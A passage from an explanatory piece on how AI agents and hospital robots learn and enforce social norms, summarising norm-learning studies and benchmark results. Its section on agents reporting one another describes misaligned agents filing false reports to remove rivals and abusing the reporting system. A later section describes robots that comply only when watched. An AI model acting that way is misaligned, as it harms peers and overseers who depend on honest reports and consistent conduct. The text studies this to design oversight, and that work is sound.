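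The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because B can accurately record the failed rescue without any moral understanding, and the nurse needs that record to improve the rules. They conflict more over Cranefield and Oren's suggestion that agents might also judge others and choose sanctions, which on Miller's view would require moral judgement that robots lack.

Cranefield and Oren describe a chart that business managers use to assign work, in which several people may be responsible for a task but exactly one is accountable for it. The hospital could use such a chart for the fallen patient. B could be the responder and C its deputy, while a named member of staff is accountable for the assignment of roles, the time limit and the state of B's battery.

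## Learning and enforcing local norms

Someone has to write down the laws, roles and time limits that coordinate a fleet, but many of a hospital's norms are unwritten. Staff on one ward may expect robots to wait outside during the shift handover, while staff on the next may want them to come in quietly and leave the linen by the door. A new robot needs what researchers call normative competence, the ability to infer a community's norms from behaviour and sanctions and to act on them.

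### Why no list is complete

There are too many norms to list. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that communities classify almost every behaviour as acceptable or not, that these classifications can change within a single series of interactions, and that people often leave them partly unstated.

Even a written norm may differ from the one people enforce. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a speed limit, whose enforcement can depend on whether visibility was poor or children were nearby. A hospital sign might limit robots to one metre per second, but staff may object to that speed beside a patient on crutches and ignore a robot going twice as fast down an empty corridor at night.

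A complete list of norms would also go out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that if robots learn norms from texts such as children's stories, even stories only ten years old may contain parenting norms that have gone out of fashion. A robot that cannot discard such norms may help perpetuate them.

One response is to rely less on rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models, according to which clear rules are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement can adapt. But even a robot with good judgement has to learn on ward 3 that staff keep the left-hand lift free for beds after six.

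Norm enforcement varies too. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that rules about punishment, called metanorms, differ substantially between societies. Sanctions often come without an explanation. Wynn and colleagues mention silence, avoidance and exclusion, none of which identifies the rule the offender broke.

### Inferring a corridor rule

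In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) treat norm learning as inference. Their agents assume that everyone follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. When another agent passes up something that would benefit it, a norm may explain why, so the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate norm.

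Suppose robot D comes from a new supplier and has to learn which side of the corridor to use. It considers three candidate rules and gives each the same probability:

- Always: keep left at all times.
- Visiting hours: keep left between 2 and 7 p.m.
- Beds: keep left when there is a bed in the corridor.

Keeping right is worth 1 to a robot because it is quicker, but knowingly breaking a rule subtracts 3 from an action's value. Following Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, D assumes that the other robots know the rule and usually take the better option, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value. If a rule requires robots to keep left, left has a value of 0 and right has a value of 1 − 3 = −2, so a robot keeps left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If no rule applies, right has a value of 1, and the robot keeps left with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27.

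D then observes three things, with no bed in the corridor at any point:

1. At 3 p.m., A and C both keep left. The probability of this is 0.88² = 0.78 under "always" and "visiting hours", and 0.27² = 0.07 under "beds".
2. At 8 p.m., B keeps right. The probability is 0.12 under "always" and 0.73 under the other two.
3. A nurse reprimands B. D assumes that nurses reprimand 60 percent of violations and, for unrelated reasons, 5 percent of permitted moves.

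After each observation, D multiplies the probability of every rule by the probability of the observation under that rule, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| | Always | Visiting hours | Beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A and C keep left at 3 p.m. | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| B keeps right at 8 p.m. | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| The nurse reprimands B | 64% | 33% | 3% |

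At first, B's move makes it seem that the rule ends with visiting hours, because robots break rules less often than they make permitted moves. The reprimand reverses this and changes what D should do at 8 p.m. Before the reprimand, keeping right had an expected loss of 0.13 × 3 = 0.39, less than the 1 that D would gain. Afterwards, the expected loss is 0.64 × 3 = 1.92, so D keeps left.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments had no sanctions, so the nurse's reprimand extends their method. They note that a sanction can be evidence of a norm as well as a motive to follow it. Their learner faces a harder problem than D, because several norms can hold at once. To save computation, it updates its belief in each candidate norm separately.

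In the main test, one learner spent 300 steps with three experienced agents in a simulated orchard beside a river. The experienced agents followed up to five norms out of 68 candidates, including a duty for cleaners to clean the river and one for farmers to pay them in apples. With all five in force, the learner identified 83 percent of them with at least 95 percent confidence, whereas earlier methods that learn habits from sanctions needed millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it learned that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty, because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty. It also tended to miss the farmers' duty to pay. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples, and when they failed, the learner often took this as evidence against the duty.

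Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then tested whether norms persist as members change. Six agents each lived for a fixed number of steps, and when one died, a newcomer who knew none of the norms replaced it. At the start, three agents knew the norms. The prohibition on eating too many apples passed to newcomers even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably persist even when agents lived for 600 steps, and groups forgot the ones they had started with. One reason is that an obligation tied to a role gives newcomers few examples, since a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Agents also reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow, and sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through.

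A hospital that replaced its robots one at a time might see the same pattern. New robots would see others keeping the corridor clear all day, but could go months without seeing one stay with a fallen patient. The hospital should write that duty down, even if it lets robots learn the other norms by watching.

### NormGym: learning a norm nobody could know

NormGym, the simulated community by Li and colleagues, tests whether current AI models can learn norms from the people around them. Its norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't succeed by recalling familiar customs from its training. There are 50 of them, in four families:

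| Family | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Agents in orange leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a café with five to nine other agents. At least one of them ignores the norm, so there are violations to learn from. At each step, the model chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. Its final guess then stays fixed for six test episodes, three in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. In each episode, it has to reach a destination such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. Joint success means completing the whole task without a single violation. These are the joint success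 rates:

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human runs | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

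(The columns for the four families show results in the café.)

The models struggled mainly to find out what the norm was. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7 percent for completing the tasks in the café, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually complied once it knew the norm. Four smaller models scored between 0 and 3.3 percent for joint success. The human figures come from the best run on each of 25 norms, so they show that people can solve the tasks but don't measure average human performance.

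The models learned mainly from their own violations. Their guesses improved less after they saw another agent break the norm, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96 it saw 173 such moves go unpunished, but it kept the guess until one of its own moves was penalised. NormGym marks every violation, so a single unpunished move refuted the guess. Human participants mostly reported learning from watching others, or from both others' experience and their own. A delivery robot that learned as these models do would have to get in the way of a bed before learning to avoid it.

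Claude Opus 5 also tended to infer extra rules, like the learner in the orchard. About 43 percent of the rules in its final guesses had no basis in the actual norm. In one case, it correctly described how to queue but added an exit route and areas to keep out of.

Li and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training method combined two exercises, choosing a permitted move and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and raised the model's joint success rate from 0 to 13.7 percent. The model got much better at the exercises, and its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4 to 83.6 percent. But the training did not fix the main weakness, because the model's guesses still hardly changed after it watched other agents.

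NormGym is simpler than a real hospital ward. One norm holds throughout, the other agents follow scripts, and every violation gets an immediate, visible mark. The prompt also includes an instruction to look for a norm. On a ward, a reprimand may come late, be mistaken or reflect only one nurse's preference. Successors to the leading models in the test already exist and may do better.

### Copying habits along with the norm

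Wynn and colleagues studied a less informative sanction. In their test, a newcomer run by a small model joins two other AI agents in debating difficult exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows their norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they reply "No response." The test uses 48 such norms, all unlikely to appear in training data.

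A newcomer that only remembered earlier debates rarely learned the norm, even when a leading model wrote its messages. It did much better when a separate component inferred the norm and edited those messages, though the results varied with the model and the type of norm.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The better a model followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied. In one case, the norm was to include a particular symbol, but the model inferred that it also had to include a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

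The models kept copying even when it hurt their performance. When messages were limited to 200 words and the habits were ones such as writing a sonnet before answering, the strongest model's accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer when doing so has a downside.

Li and colleagues found less of this problem. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model kept its perfect score on six. The difference may be partly due to the type of feedback. A red X marks a particular move, which helps to rule out a habit if skipping it never draws one, while silence could be a response to anything in the message. If robot A always pauses at the pharmacy door because its sensor is slow, a newcomer whose only feedback is silence may start pausing there too.

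### Learning what to punish

A community can also learn which behaviour to sanction. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that do this without being given the norm. Each agent sees all the sanctions and uses them to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees another doing. An agent gets a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and in most of the experiments it gets a penalty twice as large for punishing when the classifier doesn't.

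In one of their games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of each colour grow faster the more of that colour there are, so the group does best by planting only one. But half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and they would all rather eat than plant. Agents punish one another with a "zapping" beam. Groups with the classifier settled more firmly on one colour and earned more. They zapped about as often as groups without it, so the gain came from how they used the beam.

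The norm that emerged depended partly on luck, because the classifier amplified whatever pattern of punishment appeared early on. Some groups settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred. Hospital robots that learned from a log of complaints could similarly end up enforcing the tastes of the first few people to complain.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier after a while, because otherwise the early gains disappeared. This may be because effective punishment makes the offence rare, so the classifier no longer receives examples of it. The same problem affects anyone who learns norms only from sanctions, because nobody is sanctioned when everyone follows the norm.

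### The case for silly rules

Arbitrary norms may be useful even though following them helps nobody directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these norms "silly rules" and give the example of arrows made by the Awá, a people in Brazil. Awá men keep their arrows warm in smoke, though on nine hunting trips they carried 402 and used nine. They use only dark feathers, except for one man, who is mocked for using bright ones. A robot that learned only what makes an arrow fly well would break the community's rules.

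Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such rules give people information about enforcement. Suppose a new nurse wants to know whether colleagues will object when a robot blocks a resuscitation team, which may happen twice a year. If robots also have to flash their lights before entering the lift, the nurse can see many times a day whether anyone objects when a robot doesn't.

In simulations with groups of 100 agents, groups with many silly rules kept more of their members after a false alarm about enforcement. They also broke up faster when enforcement really had declined, which was an advantage because membership was no longer worthwhile. These benefits appeared only when the rules took little from members' payoffs. When members lost 0.02 per interaction by showing that they would punish violations, compared with 1 at stake when an important rule applied, groups with many silly rules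 soon collapsed. The model also assumes that each member punishes either all violations or none, whereas real staff might overlook the lights and still protect the resuscitation team.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found that silly rules may also help by giving agents practice at enforcement. Their agents eat berries of 24 kinds, one of which is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps later and cuts the value of each further berry from 4 to 1. Under a taboo, eating the poisonous berry changes how the agent looks to others. An agent that punishes another loses 20 and its target loses 35, but if the target has broken a taboo, the punisher also receives 35, for a net gain of 15.

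Without a taboo, groups never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because its effects came too late for agents to connect them with eating it. With the taboo, they learned to punish those who ate it and then to avoid it themselves. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, gave them more practice at both. They ate less poison and were less likely to relapse into punishing the innocent. However, the second taboo increased the group's total reward only in the middle stages of training, perhaps because enforcing a pointless rule also lowers reward. Each correct punishment reduced the group's total reward by 20 points, and each mistaken one reduced it by 55.

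A newcomer should not dismiss a norm just because it seems to serve no purpose. But that doesn't mean a hospital should invent pointless rules for its robots, since it can teach them the important ones directly.

### When agents report one another

If the hospital used robots from several companies, it could let them report one another's violations. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this idea in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* with three simulations, where language-model agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users, or fished in a shared lake. Each simulation had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Half the agents were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt told some of the bad agents to win at all costs, and made others by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

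In the simplest system, a single report permanently removed an agent. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code began filing false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt think the difference is strategic, because a marketer benefits from removing any rival, while a fishing agent benefits from reporting those who overfish the lake. Robots in the hospital have both incentives. A robot would face less competition for the docks if any rival were banned, but only accurate reports would help it get through a blocked corridor.

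Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways to handle reports. They scored each by how well it removed bad agents while keeping good ones, with 1 equivalent to removing agents at random. These are the scores against the bad agents made through unrelated training:

| Method | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Have a small language model check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
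| Check it, and remove the reporter if it is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weight them, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters did worse than chance among the chatbots. The method also removed honest reporters, because good agents and the model that checks the reports both sometimes make mistakes.

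The last method gives each agent a reputation:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of valid reports the agent has filed, f is the number of false ones, and k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3. The system checks an accusation only when the reputations behind the reports add up to at least 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough. Suppose k is 3 and an agent has filed four valid and four false reports. Its reputation is 6/(3 + 4 + 30) = 0.16, so the system would need five reports from such agents to check an accusation. If valid and false reports counted equally, its reputation would be 6/11 = 0.55, and two reports would be enough.

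This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. But when prompts explicitly told the bad agents to abuse the reporting system, removing false reporters worked better, scoring 6.83 among the chatbots, compared with 1.83 for reputation with growing penalties. The simulations sort agents into good and bad, and none of the bad ones tried to manipulate the model that checks reports.

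### Following a norm or avoiding a penalty

An agent that complies to avoid sanctions can still be maximising expected utility. The agents in Köster and colleagues' game have no preference for following rules, and avoid the forbidden berries only because others punish them for eating them. NormGym also rewards compliance. An agent gains 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 0.1 for each step and 20 for each violation. A single violation cancels the reward for both goals, while finishing 100 steps sooner adds only 10 points. A detour of 20 steps loses 2 points, so it is worth taking whenever the probability that it prevents a violation is above 10 percent. In the tests, the prompt also tells the agent to comply. A high score therefore shows that an agent has worked out the norm, but doesn't show why it complies.

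As the last-dock case showed, expected-utility theory can also describe an agent that cares about the norm itself. Sontuoso (2024) writes in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* that game-theoretic models of social norms typically let people's utility depend on their beliefs about how well their actions match the group's standards. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents similarly subtract utility for each violation, even though nobody punishes them.

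A penalty-avoider and a norm-follower can therefore both maximise expected utility, but they will behave differently when the chance or size of a sanction changes. Suppose robot C would gain g by breaking the rules to take the last dock, with probability p of being caught and facing a sanction of size S.

- A penalty-avoider takes the dock if g is greater than pS.
- A norm-follower that assigns its own cost N to the violation takes it if g is greater than pS + N.
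- A norm-follower that treats the norm as a constraint never takes it.

If S is 10 and N is 6, they behave as follows:

| Situation | Penalty-avoider | Norm as a cost | Norm as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse is watching (g = 4, p = 0.9) | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Nobody is around (g = 4, p = 0.1) | Takes the dock | Waits | Waits |
| Nobody is around, and charging is worth more (g = 8, p = 0.1) | Takes the dock | Takes the dock | Waits |

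Reducing the sanction has the same effect as removing the nurse. If S falls to 1, the penalty-avoider takes the dock even while the nurse watches.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes a similar measure for people, based on how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. It suggests most people have mixed motives. *Punish and Voice*, a study of punishment and cooperation, likewise models compliance as depending on both how salient the norm is and a calculation of personal benefit.

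One of Li and colleagues' experiments comes close to such a test. They trained simple reinforcement-learning agents in NormGym without penalties for violations or collisions, but left the red marks visible. One version completed every task in the café, but the marks alone made little difference to its behaviour, and it completed the tasks without a violation in only 6.7 percent of episodes. With the penalties restored, this joint success rate rose only to 8.0 percent, and the score for completing tasks fell to 10.7 percent. These agents spent more than half their steps waiting, much like the hospital robot that stays in its dock when the penalty for straying is too high.

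Testing a more capable agent is harder, because sanctions are also evidence that a norm is in force. If nurses stop reprimanding robots for taking the last dock, a norm-follower may reasonably conclude that the norm has lapsed. The hospital could avoid this by exempting C from sanctions while letting it see that nurses still reprimand A and B. If C then starts taking the last dock, it had probably held back because of the penalty.

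Other behaviour can help distinguish a robot that cares about a norm from one that only avoids penalties. A robot that only avoids penalties has a reason to wait until the nurse turns away before breaking the norm, and usually has no reason to report a violation that nobody saw. Punishing others is weaker evidence that a robot cares about a norm, since Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do it for a bonus.

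No set of trials can fully settle the question. A robot that waits in an empty corridor may be doing so only because it has inferred that there is a hidden camera. If a robot has a normative supervisor, engineers can check whether the software removes forbidden actions before it compares rewards. A language model has no such list of instructions for engineers to inspect, so the hospital would have to rely mainly on trials and repeat them whenever the supplier updated the model.
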